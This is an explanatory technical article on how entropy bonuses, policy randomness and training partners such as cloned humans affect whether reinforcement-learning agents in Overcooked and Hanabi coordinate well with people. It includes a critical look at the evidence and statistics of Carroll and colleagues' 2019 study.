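# Entropy regularisation, policy stochasticity and how well trained agents work with people

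## What is the disagreement about?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm makes the actions that led to more reward more probable. Two agents trained this way on a shared reward can become an excellent team, but often neither becomes a good partner for a person. An agent that plays a cooperative game almost perfectly with its training partner can do badly with a human who plays sensibly but differently.

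Several changes to training reduce the problem, and many of them involve randomness. One is the entropy bonus, a term in the training update that rewards an agent for keeping its choices random. Others train the agent with a partner that makes errors, or with a wider range of partners. Researchers disagree about why these changes help. The randomness may matter in itself, or it may only be an easy way to produce something else that matters, such as experience of unusual situations.

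An agent's policy gives the probability that it will take each action in each situation. A simulated cook who stands at a stove with an onion might put it in the pot with probability 0.8, wait with probability 0.15 and walk away with probability 0.05. A policy is stochastic if it gives more than one action a real chance in the same situation, as this one does. Whoever runs the agent can draw each action at random according to these probabilities or always take the most probable one, which is called greedy play.

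### Two cooperative games

Most of the evidence comes from two games. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built the first as a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen drawn on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, let them cook for 20 time steps, tip the soup onto a plate and serve it, and each soup earns the team 20 points. At every step a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever it is facing. The aim is to serve as many soups as possible in the time allowed, which was 400 steps in the original experiments. Five kitchens became the standard test:

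- Cramped Room is a small shared space in which the cooks easily collide.
- Asymmetric Advantages puts one cook in a better position to load the pots and the other in a better position to serve.
- Coordination Ring makes the cooks travel between opposite corners without blocking each other.
- Forced Coordination is laid out so that neither cook can serve a soup alone.
- Counter Circuit rewards a trick that is easy to miss: passing onions across the counter is quicker than carrying them around it.

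Both cooks see the whole kitchen. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that any difficulty in coordinating therefore comes from the partner's behaviour, not from hidden information.

Hanabi is the opposite case. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed this card game as a test for AI because players see everyone's cards except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, ranked 1 to 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour in rising order and scores a point for each card in a stack, so the maximum is 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight shared tokens to give a hint, which identifies all the cards of one colour or one rank in a teammate's hand. Discarding a card restores a token. The game ends after three wrongly played cards. The published rules then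 give a score of zero, though many researchers count the cards already in the stacks.

Hanabi players have too few hints to identify every card the team needs, so good players also read meaning into the choice of hint. If a teammate points out a single red card early in the game, that card is probably playable. People can infer this on the spot, but agents trained together often arrive at signals that nobody could work out. Carroll and colleagues cite agents that hinted "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable.

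### Partners and strangers

The usual way to train a cooperative agent is self-play, in which its partner is a copy of itself or another agent that learns alongside it. Such a pair can settle on a convention, meaning an arbitrary way of coordinating that works only if both partners follow it. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robots that avoid collisions by swerving left or right. Either side works equally well, and each pair trained in self-play settles on one. But when robots from separate training runs are paired, they crash half the time.

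Pairing separately trained agents in this way is called cross-play. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, measure how badly an agent copes with strangers by the difference between its self-play and cross-play scores, called the self-play to cross-play gap. This gap can be very large. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained twelve Hanabi agents with one standard method. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with their own training partners, but only 2.52 with one another.

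These agents lacked zero-shot coordination, the ability to work well with a partner they have never met. Hu and colleagues illustrate it with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and earn a point if they choose the same one. With no way to tell the levers apart, they can only guess, and they match one time in ten. Suppose the reward for one lever is then lowered to 0.9 points. A self-play pair will ignore that lever, because it can agree on one of the nine that still give a full point. Two strangers do best if they both choose it, because it is the only lever that stands out.

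Cross-play is popular because it is easy to run. If agents produced by one method cannot cooperate even with each other, they are unlikely to cooperate with people. But agents that cooperate well with each other may still cooperate poorly with people. Hu and colleagues also tested a self-play Hanabi agent that scored 20.99, a good cross-play score, with agents that differed from it only in their random training seed. Twenty members of a board game club, who knew the game but were not experts, averaged 9.15 with it.

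Tests with people are expensive, and as *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) notes, researchers increasingly use human proxies, programs that stand in for a person. They usually build these by behaviour cloning, which trains a model on recorded human games to predict what the person did next in each situation. The model outputs a probability for each action, so a cloned human is itself a policy, and normally a stochastic one. Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people for each kitchen and split the recordings in two. They used a clone made from one half as a training partner and a clone made from the other half as the human proxy in tests.

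The proxy is a rough substitute for people. The clones scored well below the average person in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, and unlike people, they do not adjust to their partner during a game. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) still relies on cloned humans in the original five kitchens, while *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) combines them with a study of 40 live participants.

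### Why a partner's mistake costs more when the reward is shared

Self-play has produced programs that beat human experts at Go and StarCraft without needing to practise with humans first. Carroll and colleagues use two small game trees to explain why self-play is riskier in a cooperative game. In each tree the agent moves left or right, and then the person moves left or right.

In the competitive tree, the person wants to minimise the agent's score. The agent considers the worst that a capable opponent could do after each of its moves and goes right, where the worst outcome is 3 points. If the person then blunders, the agent gets 7, since an opponent's mistake can only raise the score above the worst case.

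In the cooperative tree, both players want a high score. The best outcome, worth 8 points, is on the left, but the pair only reaches it if the person follows with the correct move. The agent goes left, the person makes the wrong move, and the pair gets 1 point, the worst result available. The agent had planned for the best possible partner, so its plan did not protect against any other.

This can happen even when nobody makes a mistake. Bard and colleagues point out that in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, equilibria (combinations of strategies that neither player can improve on alone) are interchangeable, so a player can take a part from any of them and lose nothing. When the players share a reward, halves of two different excellent strategies may not work together, as the examples of the levers and the swerving robots show. There are apparent exceptions, since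 mixed teams of humans and AI agents have done well in the video games Dota and Capture the Flag. Carroll and colleagues suspect that this may be due to the agents' individual skill rather than an ability to coordinate.

### One idle cook, five explanations

Asymmetric Advantages has two pots. Carroll and colleagues noticed that their self-play agents used only the top one, whereas people use both. A person would start filling the bottom pot while the agent waited for them to deliver a soup from the top one. An agent trained with a cloned human learned to use either pot, depending on the circumstances. Carroll and colleagues present this as an informal observation, and at least five explanations fit it.

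Perhaps the agent is too predictable in its own actions. A nearly deterministic agent that is waiting will keep waiting until the situation changes. A more stochastic agent would eventually move away, possibly towards the bottom pot, and might return to a situation it can handle. If this is the reason, the benefit comes from acting randomly while playing with the person, and greedy play should remove it.

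Alternatively, the training partner may have been too predictable. If the partner had occasionally dropped an onion into the bottom pot, even by accident, the agent could have earned reward by completing and serving that soup. This explanation doesn't require the agent to act randomly after training, or the partner's errors to look human.

Another possible factor is state coverage, the share of situations an agent may meet at test time that it also met in training. An agent that has only trained with the bottom pot empty has had no feedback on what to do when the pot is full, so its behaviour there is close to arbitrary. Gessler and colleagues describe such behaviour even in Cramped Room, the simplest kitchen. When a person leaves plates on several counters, trained agents may stand in a corner or repeatedly pick up and put down the same onion, although they can perform every step the next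 soup requires. If coverage is what matters, the source of the unfamiliar situations should make no difference, so starting some training games with the bottom pot already full should help even if the partner stays the same.

The idle cook might also be following a convention. "We use the top pot" is a perfectly good arrangement between two copies of the same agent, and on this account the agent is waiting for a partner to do its half. More coverage need not cure that. An agent could train in plenty of kitchens with a full bottom pot and still wait at the top one, if its training partner always came back there. It would need a policy that does not depend on the arbitrary choice. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, study policies of this sort, which treat interchangeable options alike. (A Dec-POMDP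 is the standard mathematical model of a shared-reward game in which each player may see only part of the situation.)

The remaining explanation, which Carroll and colleagues favour, is that the agent trained with a cloned human did better because it had learned how people behave. People fill the bottom pot, so the agent prepared for that. A partner that makes occasional random errors would be a poor replacement for the clone, because filling a pot takes three trips with an onion and such a partner would rarely make all three by accident.

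These explanations can all be true, and some may describe different stages of the same process. A partner that acts randomly leads the agent into situations that a steadier partner would never create, so randomness can increase state coverage. It can also weaken conventions. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) describes agents whose policies become broader because they train with a partner whose stochastic policy keeps changing. Because such a partner's actions carry less information about its cards, the agents must rely more on the literal content of hints and less on private codes.

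This overlap makes experiments hard to interpret. The cloned human in Overcooked resembles people, but it also acts more randomly than a self-play agent. Carroll and colleagues raised the possibility that the extra variety of situations was all that mattered, though they thought it unlikely. The effects of an entropy bonus in self-play are even harder to separate, because the agent and its partner are copies and the bonus makes both more random. This takes them into more situations and may also keep them from settling on a convention. Forkel and colleagues remove one of these factors by training with a large bonus and then switching to greedy play, so any improvement that remains cannot come from agents acting at random during the test.

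## How does an entropy bonus keep a policy random?

A training algorithm can only reward randomness if it can measure it, and the usual measure is entropy. For a policy π in a situation s, the entropy is

H = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

The sum runs over the actions a that the agent could take, and π(a|s) is the probability of each one. The entropy is zero when one action has probability 1, and reaches its maximum of log n when all n actions are equally likely. The cook in the earlier example, whose three actions had probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, has an entropy of about 0.61, using natural logarithms. A cook who chose evenly among the three would have an entropy of 1.10.

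The entropy bonus multiplies this number by a coefficient, α, and adds the result to whatever the algorithm is trying to maximise.

### Why training without a bonus leads to certainty

Most of the agents in the Overcooked and Hanabi experiments were trained with policy-gradient methods. A neural network gives every action a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. After some games, the algorithm compares the reward that followed each action with the reward predicted for that situation. The difference is the action's advantage. The algorithm raises the scores of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the scores of actions with a negative one.

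In a game that ends after one choice, an agent earns 1.0 for going left and 0.8 for going right. If it goes left with probability p, its average reward is 0.8 + 0.2p, which keeps increasing until p = 1. The average update to the gap between its scores for left and right is proportional to 0.2 × p(1 − p). This shrinks as p approaches 1 but stays positive, so training keeps pushing the agent towards always going left. The same would happen more slowly if going right earned 0.999.

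The drift is harmless if the agent becomes certain of the better action. But suppose a few lucky results early in training lead it to go right 99 per cent of the time, when going right is the worse move. The factor p(1 − p) is then about 0.01, compared with 0.25 at even odds, so the agent corrects its mistake about 25 times more slowly than it would have at the start. In a longer game it may never correct it, because a good first move often helps only if good later moves follow, and the agent has not practised those.

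Mnih and colleagues reported in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that the bonus improved exploration by keeping the agent from settling too early on a suboptimal deterministic policy. The paper did much to make the bonus standard. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), which studies a four-player card game, agents trained without a bonus became steadily less random throughout training. The best coefficient tried was 0.05, and larger ones made the agents play worse.

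### Where the bonus stops the drift

With a bonus, the average update in the left-or-right game is proportional to p(1 − p) × (0.2 − αz), where z is the gap between the two scores. The bonus adds the −αz term, which opposes the agent's preference more strongly as the gap grows. The two terms cancel when z = 0.2/α. Softmax makes the ratio of the two probabilities equal to exp(z), so the agent ends up going left exp(0.2/α) times as often as it goes right.

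| α | Goes left | Goes right | Average reward if actions are sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| 0.01 | nearly 1 | about 2 in a billion | 1.00 |

The same thing happens with any number of actions. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, give a short proof, which goes as follows for an ordinary entropy bonus. Let v(a) be the value of each action, and let π* be the policy that gives each action a probability of exp(v(a)/α)/Z, where Z is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives v(a) = α log π*(a) + α log Z. Putting this into the quantity to be maximised, average value plus α times entropy, turns it into

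α log Z − α Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π*(a))

The first term does not depend on the policy. The sum in the second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets are identical. So the best policy is π*, with action probabilities proportional to exp(value/α).

The bonus keeps the actions in order of value, so the most valuable action is still the most probable, whatever the coefficient, and greedy play would earn the full reward of 1.0 in all three rows of the table. The bonus also gives equally valuable actions equal probabilities. Without it, nothing in the algorithm favours an even split, and chance fluctuations during training can push the policy towards one of the actions. The even split is part of the reason agents trained separately with a large bonus can be compatible.

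In a game with many moves, the value of an action depends on what happens afterwards. Forkel and colleagues work out where training settles for an idealised policy that stores a separate score for every action in every situation. Each score ends up equal to Q/α minus a constant shared by all the actions in that situation. Q is the reward the agent can expect if it takes the action and all the players then carry on with their random policies. An agent that switches to greedy play after such training stops making random moves, but it still chooses the actions that work best when everybody makes errors. For instance, a narrow passage past another cook might be the shortest way to the stove, but if both cooks often step the wrong way, the longer route can have a higher Q.

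### Why the same coefficient can mean different things

The balance point depends on value divided by the coefficient α, so the effect of a given coefficient depends on the size of the rewards. Schulman and colleagues note that rescaling the rewards can eliminate the coefficient. If the left-or-right game gave 10 and 8 points instead of 1.0 and 0.8, a coefficient of 0.1 would make the agent almost certain to choose the higher-scoring option, as 0.01 does in the table. A programmer who counts an Overcooked soup as 1 point instead of 20 has to divide the coefficient by 20 to get the same policy.

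Many programs complicate this further by normalising advantages. They subtract the average advantage in each batch of training data and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of the advantages' spread. Doubling every reward then no longer changes the push from the rewards, but the strength of the bonus now depends on the batch. With a standard deviation of 5, a coefficient of 0.1 acts like 0.5 would without normalisation. In the left-or-right game at even odds, the two advantages are +0.1 and −0.1 and their standard deviation is 0.1, so the same coefficient acts like 0.01. An agent that would have settled at a probability of 0.88 moves towards certainty instead. The spread of advantages also changes as the agent learns, so the effect of a constant coefficient changes within a single run.

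The same entropy bonus can also have different effects on different sets of tasks. *Magistral* (2025), a report on training language models, describes entropy falling on mathematics problems but rising uncontrollably on a mixture of mathematics and code, with the same coefficient. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) says the initial policy matters too, citing a large study by Andrychowicz and colleagues that used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the most common policy-gradient method, on five simulated robot tasks. They suggest that a careful choice of initial policy already provides useful exploration, and that PPO's own limit on the size of each update controls how the policy changes. If so, an entropy bonus would be less useful.

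Forkel and colleagues found no earlier work on Overcooked that used PPO with an entropy coefficient above 0.1, and some of it used values as low as 0.005. A coefficient 20 times larger does not show that one project's agents were regularised 20 times more strongly than another's, unless both projects used the same reward scale and normalisation.

### Two kinds of entropy regularisation

Researchers use the name "entropy regularisation" for two different methods. One is the entropy bonus, which *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* (2026) traces from a 1991 paper by Williams and Peng to work by Mnih and colleagues in 2016 and to PPO. The other is maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which makes entropy part of the goal. It began with Ziebart and colleagues in 2008, and its best-known algorithm is soft actor-critic, which Haarnoja and colleagues published in 2018 for tasks such as controlling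 robots.

The bonus in most PPO programs takes the situations in the training data as given and makes the policy more random in each of them. The maximum-entropy objective also rewards the agent for getting into situations where it will be able to act randomly later. Forkel and colleagues write the difference between the two updates as a formula. Leaving out the discount that makes later rewards count for less, it is

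α × E[ Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ) × (Hₜ₊₁ + Hₜ₊₂ + …) ]

Here E is an average over games, aₜ is the action at step t, and ∇log π(aₜ) is the direction in which to change the network to make that action more likely. The bracket contains the policy's entropy at all later steps. Unlike the ordinary bonus, the maximum-entropy update therefore treats later entropy like a reward, making an action more likely if a lot of randomness followed it.

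Forkel and colleagues demonstrate the consequences with a game that contains ten meaningless actions. A simpler example with two doors shows the principle. Behind the left door the agent has only one possible action. Behind the right door it has ten, and none of them earns anything. An agent with the ordinary bonus has no reason to prefer either door, so it chooses each half the time. Under the maximum-entropy objective, the right door is worth an extra α log 10, because the agent can choose at random among the ten actions. The agent chooses each door with probability proportional to the exponential of its value divided by α, so it is ten times as likely to choose the right door as the left, a probability of 0.91.

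The usual notation makes the entropy bonus easy to confuse with the maximum-entropy objective. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, writes the bonus as the average entropy over the states that the policy visits. Changing the policy also changes which states it visits, and a strict reading of the formula would include that effect, which gives the maximum-entropy objective. PPO programs ignore the effect, and Forkel and colleagues point out that the resulting update is not, in general, the gradient of any objective. The two methods are equivalent only when the game lasts a single round.

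The choice matters more in some settings than in others. On Atari video games, Schulman and colleagues found that entropy-regularised versions of two common methods did as well as the standard versions or slightly better. *Residual Policy Gradient* (2025) compared PPO without entropy, PPO with two forms of bonus and a maximum-entropy version on simulated robots. On average, the maximum-entropy version did about as well as the others or somewhat better. One form of bonus used the same parameters as the maximum-entropy version and a similar update, but could behave completely differently during learning. The other form needed a different coefficient and might have improved with more tuning, so the comparison is not quite fair to it.

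### What the bonus changes besides randomness

The traditional reason for using an entropy bonus is exploration, because an agent that keeps trying different actions may discover a better one. Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, found a second benefit in an experiment that required no exploration. They placed an agent in the corner of a five-by-five grid with a good reward in one corner and a worse one in another. They calculated each update exactly from complete knowledge of the grid, rather than having the agent learn from trial games. About a quarter of the starting policies led to the worse reward, but none did when they added an entropy bonus and gradually reduced it during training.

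An agent that is almost certain to head for the worse reward sits on a plateau in the optimisation landscape, where small changes to its policy hardly change its expected reward. The tiny p(1 − p) in the left-or-right game has the same effect. A valley of bad policies separates this plateau from the better solution, and an algorithm that only climbs can't cross it. Adding entropy tilts the plateau, which gives the algorithm a slope to climb, and can also fill in the valley.

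Ahmed and colleagues then trained simulated robots, setting the amount of noise in their movements directly. With more noise, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker reached final rewards 2 to 8 times as high as with the least noise. For these two robots, the best learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was ten times higher at the noisiest setting than at the least noisy one. HalfCheetah, another running robot, ended up with similar rewards at every noise level. All the robots were tested with the noise switched off, so random actions during the test cannot explain the gains, and a policy learned with noise can still perform better without it. Each curve averages only five runs, and the researchers warn against fine comparisons.

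Randomness during the test can, however, make a policy more robust. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, trained a simulated robot to push a puck to a target and then put an obstacle in the way. A robot trained in the standard way always used the same route and almost always hit the obstacle. A robot trained with the maximum-entropy objective learned many routes, chose among them at random, and often got past the obstacle. The random choice explains at least part of this success, because a robot that committed to one route would depend on that route being clear.

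They also proved, more generally, that maximum-entropy training guarantees a minimum level of performance even if an adversary changes how the environment responds, provided the changes stay within a budget. That budget is at least as large as the policy's average entropy multiplied by the length of the task, so a more random policy can tolerate larger changes. To get this guarantee for the reward that matters, the designer has to train the agent on a more pessimistic version of that reward. The entropy coefficient must also be fairly large, and the proof covers the maximum-entropy objective, not the bonus in PPO.

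The theorem gives the least protection against a new partner with a different convention, which is the case that matters most here. A new partner changes how the environment responds to the agent, and such changes use up the most budget when they make the usual course of events in training very unlikely. A partner with a different convention has this effect because it rarely does what the old partner nearly always did.

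### When the final policy should be random

The bonus also leaves the finished agent acting at random, unless somebody switches to greedy play or reduces the coefficient towards the end of training. The agent in the table with α = 0.1 loses little on a single choice, but if a task required 20 correct choices in a row, each with a probability of 0.88, it would succeed about 8 per cent of the time. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, show that maximum-entropy methods can fail at control problems that need precise actions, even when methods without an entropy term succeed.

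Some games call for a random policy. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who knows your policy will beat any deterministic choice every time. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) studied two-player competitive games of this kind: a version of liar's dice, and versions of noughts and crosses and the board game Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. They measured each policy's exploitability, which is how much the best possible opponent could win against it. In 7,000 training runs, none of the four specialised algorithms they tested did better than ordinary policy-gradient methods such as PPO. Many researchers had assumed that the ordinary methods would do badly in such games and had designed more elaborate algorithms for them.

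The bonus accounted for a large part of this result. On average, coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2 gave the least exploitable policies, while the defaults in seven widely used libraries lie between 0 and 0.01. Rudolph and colleagues suggest that PPO had often looked weak because nobody had tried a large enough coefficient. With normalised advantages, they tested only coefficients from about 0.006 to 0.4, so the experiment does not show what happens without a bonus. They acknowledge that four of their five games are fairly similar, and that the specialised algorithms might have done better with other settings or longer training.

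Later work suggests that a pull towards uniform choice may not be the best way to get this benefit. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) describes a method by Maidment and colleagues that instead pulls the policy towards a moving average of its recent versions. In several benchmark games, the resulting policies were less exploitable than those trained with a uniform bonus, so keeping the policy steady during training may matter as much as spreading out its choices.

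Being hard to predict helps a card player, but in a cooperative cooking game your partner usually wants to know where you are going next. These findings therefore don't imply that randomness is useful there. When every player can see everything and the partner's policy is fixed, at least one of the best policies is always deterministic. The findings do suggest that, in cooperative games too, an algorithm may have a poor reputation because it was tested with too low an entropy coefficient.

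### Random actions and new situations

Entropy is calculated separately for each situation, so it doesn't measure how many different situations the agent reaches. An agent with high entropy can reach fewer situations in the same time than an agent with zero entropy. For example, a cook who steps left or right with equal probability has the highest entropy possible for two actions. Starting at the end of a corridor, this cook needs about 100 steps on average to get ten squares away, because most steps cancel out. A cook who always walks forward has zero entropy and gets there in ten steps.

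Useful situations are even harder to reach by chance. If getting an onion into a pot takes five particular actions in a row, a cook choosing uniformly at random among Overcooked's six actions has about one chance in 7,800 of completing the sequence per attempt. An entropy bonus helps more once the agent has learned most of the sequence, because a small departure from a good routine can lead somewhere new and still leave the agent competent enough to continue.

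Researchers who want wider coverage have therefore changed the form of the randomness as well as the amount. *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* lists several methods for robots, including one that makes the noise similar from one moment to the next, so that random movements continue for a while instead of cancelling out. *Entropy Regularization with Discounted Future State Distribution in Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) uses the entropy of the states the agent will visit, which is much closer to state coverage than the entropy of its actions. In a shared kitchen, an unpredictable partner also adds variety, even if the agent itself never moves randomly.

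## Did training with a human model help only because the model was noisy?

Carroll and colleagues trained one of their Overcooked agents with an unpredictable partner of this kind, a clone of human players. That agent worked better with people than agents trained by self-play did, and the researchers concluded that agents should learn about humans before working with them. They acknowledged that the clone's noise alone, rather than its similarity to humans, might have produced the improvement, but thought this unlikely for two reasons.

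### Why the clone was so random

They hired players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and recorded pairs of them in games of about 1,200 steps. They discarded games that ended early or scored roughly what one person could have reached alone or less, which left 12 to 17 games per kitchen. They trained five clones on the half of the games meant for the training partner and five on the half meant for the proxy, then picked one from each group by hand. They wanted the proxy to score slightly higher than the training partner, because a real person would probably outplay an imitation.

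There were too few games to imitate the players in detail. The agents trained by reinforcement learning received a complete map of the kitchen, but the clones received only 64 hand-picked features, such as the relative positions of the other cook, the nearest onion and the nearest pot. A clone also merges different people, so it can act more randomly than any of them. If half the players always walk clockwise and the other half anticlockwise, the clone learns to choose each direction half the time, and it may turn round halfway, which no player does.

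The clones also got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into each other. Carroll and colleagues made a clone take a random action once it had stood in the same position for three steps. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) suggests that clones get stuck partly because 58 per cent of the actions in the human recordings are "do nothing", so a program that imitates them will often stand still.

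As far as Carroll and colleagues could tell, the rule had no important side effects, though it means the programmers added some of the clone's noise. A person may stand at a stove for several steps while a soup cooks, but under the rule a clone there would make a random move.

### What happened in simulation

The study compared three main ways of training an agent, all based on PPO. One agent trained by self-play, and another belonged to a population of three agents that trained with each other in pairs. After each round, the algorithm replaced the weakest agent with a copy of a stronger one and slightly changed the copy's training settings.

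The remaining agent, the human-aware agent, trained with the clone. In four of the five kitchens it started in self-play and the clone gradually took over as its partner, because agents that trained with a competent clone from the start often learned to let it do all the work. In the fifth kitchen, Forced Coordination, a cook cannot score alone, so this could not happen and the agent trained with the clone throughout.

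Carroll and colleagues trained each kind of agent five times from different random seeds and tested it with the proxy in 100 games of 400 steps. The self-play and population agents had excellent scores with their own training partners, but with the proxy they struggled to match the training clone, even though the clone had only learned to imitate people. The human-aware agent did better than both.

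A weak partner lowers any team's score, so the drop from self-play does not by itself show bad coordination. Carroll and colleagues trained an agent with the proxy itself to find out how much a well-prepared agent could achieve with it. That agent scored far higher with the proxy than the self-play agents did, so the self-play agents were making poor use of their partner. The human-aware agent came closer to the proxy-trained agent's scores.

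This test still favoured the human-aware agent, because its training partner and the proxy imitated players from the same pool, used the same features and followed the same rule for getting unstuck. Carroll and colleagues say the training clone is very probably closer to the proxy than to a real person. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared clones with the recorded players in three of the kitchens and found that the clones did not cover the full range of human play. Tests with clones can therefore miss situations that people create.

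### What happened with 60 people

For the second part of the study, Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people online. Each person played all five kitchens in a fixed order with one kind of agent. In three kitchens, teams with the human-aware agent scored higher than teams with either of the other two agents. In the remaining two, they scored about as high as the better of those teams. In some kitchens they also scored significantly higher than pairs of people.

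The overall difference between the agents was statistically significant, but it depended partly on which games were counted. Some participants did nothing or left early. Many others mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps because they knew it was a program and wanted to see what would make it fail. Carroll and colleagues removed 41 such games, 15 with the population agent, 11 with the self-play agent and 15 with the human-aware agent. They also reported an analysis with excluded games restored.

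| Comparison | With exclusions | With excluded games restored |
|---|---|---|
| All three agents | F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01 | F(2,250) = 4.10, p ≈ .02 |
| Human-aware and self-play | p = .01 | p = .06 |
| Human-aware and population | p < .01 | p < .01 |

The F statistic compares the differences between the agents with the ordinary variation in scores, and p is the probability of an F at least this large if the agents were equally good. Carroll and colleagues report p < .01 for the restored data as a whole, but an F of 4.10 with this many observations gives a p of about .018.

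The exclusions are reasonable if the question is how well an agent works with someone who is trying to cooperate, and they were spread fairly evenly across the agents. But without the exclusions, the comparison with self-play, which matters most for the paper's argument, is no longer significant at the usual threshold.

The p-values may also be too small. The 224 in the first F statistic reflects the number of games, but the games came from only 60 people. If each person counted as one observation, the figure would be 57 (60 minus the number of groups, three). Someone who plays badly in one kitchen will probably play badly in the next, so five games from one person contain less information than one game each from five people.

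Conference reviewers of the paper by Carroll and colleagues raised other doubts. One pointed out that the error bars overlapped in all but two kitchens. Another suspected that players improved with practice from one kitchen to the next, because the order never changed. All three groups played the kitchens in the same order, so practice alone would not favour one agent, but it would make the kitchens harder to compare.

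The differences between kitchens suggest that noise alone does not explain the benefit. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where the clone was a very poor model of people, the human-aware agent did less well. Carroll and colleagues suggest that it had learned to work with a partner that did not behave like a person. If noise alone were enough, a clone with the wrong habits should have been almost as useful as an accurate one.

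Another possible reason is that a clone that cannot play these kitchens properly gives its partner little practice at the later steps of the task, whether or not it plays like a person. In Forced Coordination, for instance, one cook has to pass onions and plates to the other. If the clone rarely passes anything, the agent has little chance to learn what to do next.

### How people make up for a difficult partner

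The human-aware agent had a smaller advantage with people than with the proxy. One reason is that the clone resembled the proxy more closely than it resembled real people. Another is that people change how they play.

In Cramped Room, a self-play agent that had picked up a soup always took the same route to the serving counter. If someone stood in the top right corner, the agent tried to go through them. A clone can't learn from this, so it can block the same route all game. People noticed the pattern and moved aside. In Coordination Ring, self-play agents usually would go in only one direction, clockwise or anticlockwise, during a particular part of the task, and collisions continued until the person gave way.

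People's ability to adapt helps the worst partners most. Someone who works out a stubborn agent's route can recover many of the points the pair would otherwise lose, but there is less to recover with an agent that already makes room for others. This narrows the gap between the two teams' scores, even though the person paired with the stubborn agent adjusts much more. The human-aware agent could not learn to take advantage of people's adaptation, because its training partner never adapted.

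A team's score does not measure this extra work, so two agents with similar scores may not be equally good to work with.

An agent trained with a partner that was noisy but not humanlike might do badly with the proxy but acceptably with people, because people can adapt to the agent's habits. A test with the proxy alone would then overstate how much the training partner's resemblance to people matters.

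### Could a population have supplied the missing variety?

The rival explanation is that the clone helped only because its randomness led the agent into a wider variety of situations. Carroll and colleagues first reply that population training should also make an agent more robust, because it has to work with several partners, yet the population agents had the same trouble with people as the self-play agents. This reply is weak because the population had little variety. Its three members had the same type of neural network and learned together, so they could have settled on a shared convention, such as always using the top pot. The selection step reduced the variety further, because when the algorithm replaced the weakest agent with a copy of another, two of the three started the next round with the same policy.

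The algorithm also judged the agents by how well they scored with one another, which rewards a convention that all three follow. An agent that differed by using the bottom pot would have given the others useful experience, but it would also have lowered the team's score and might have been removed next. The result shows that this small population was not enough, but it gives little evidence about populations whose members play in clearly different ways.

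The self-play and human-aware agents had the same entropy coefficient, 0.1, so a stronger entropy bonus cannot explain why the human-aware agent did better. Its final policy could still have been more random, because the effect of a coefficient depends on the rewards, and a less reliable partner changes the rewards. Only measuring the entropy of both agents' final policies would settle that.

The population agents started with a coefficient of 0.5, five times as large, with no visible benefit. A larger bonus may therefore not always produce a better partner, but this is a poor test of the bonus because the learning rate and other settings also differed, and the coefficient could change during training. Each time the algorithm altered an agent's settings, it had a one-in-three chance of multiplying the coefficient by 0.75 or 1.25. Six reductions would have brought it below 0.1. Selection may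 have favoured reductions, since a team that makes fewer random moves usually scores more.

The agents the 60 people played with also had slightly different settings from those listed in the paper. Carroll and colleagues improved the settings after the user study and repeated only the simulations. The equal coefficients therefore rule out a difference in the bonus in the simulations, but the bonus was only probably the same in the study with people.

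### What the planners could and could not show

The other reply concerns planners, which search for a good sequence of actions from whatever situation they are in. They do not rely on practice, so they are at no disadvantage in new situations. If the human-aware agent did well only because it had encountered more situations, a planner should do at least as well.

Carroll and colleagues tested a planner that assumes both cooks will follow the best joint plan. At each step it works out that plan, takes its own first action, sees what the partner did and plans again. It scored higher than the self-play agents when paired with a copy of itself, but with the proxy it scored far below what an agent that knew the proxy could reach. Much of the loss seemed to come from the planner's assumption that its partner would move as efficiently as possible, whereas human play is much slower.

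This is good evidence that an agent needs reasonable expectations about what its partner will do next, as well as the ability to act in any situation. In one of the paper's examples, a person is close to the plates and the agent is facing a pot that needs another onion. The person would be more useful fetching the onion, but seems to be going for a plate. An agent that assumes the person will follow the best plan will also go for a plate, and nobody will fill the pot.

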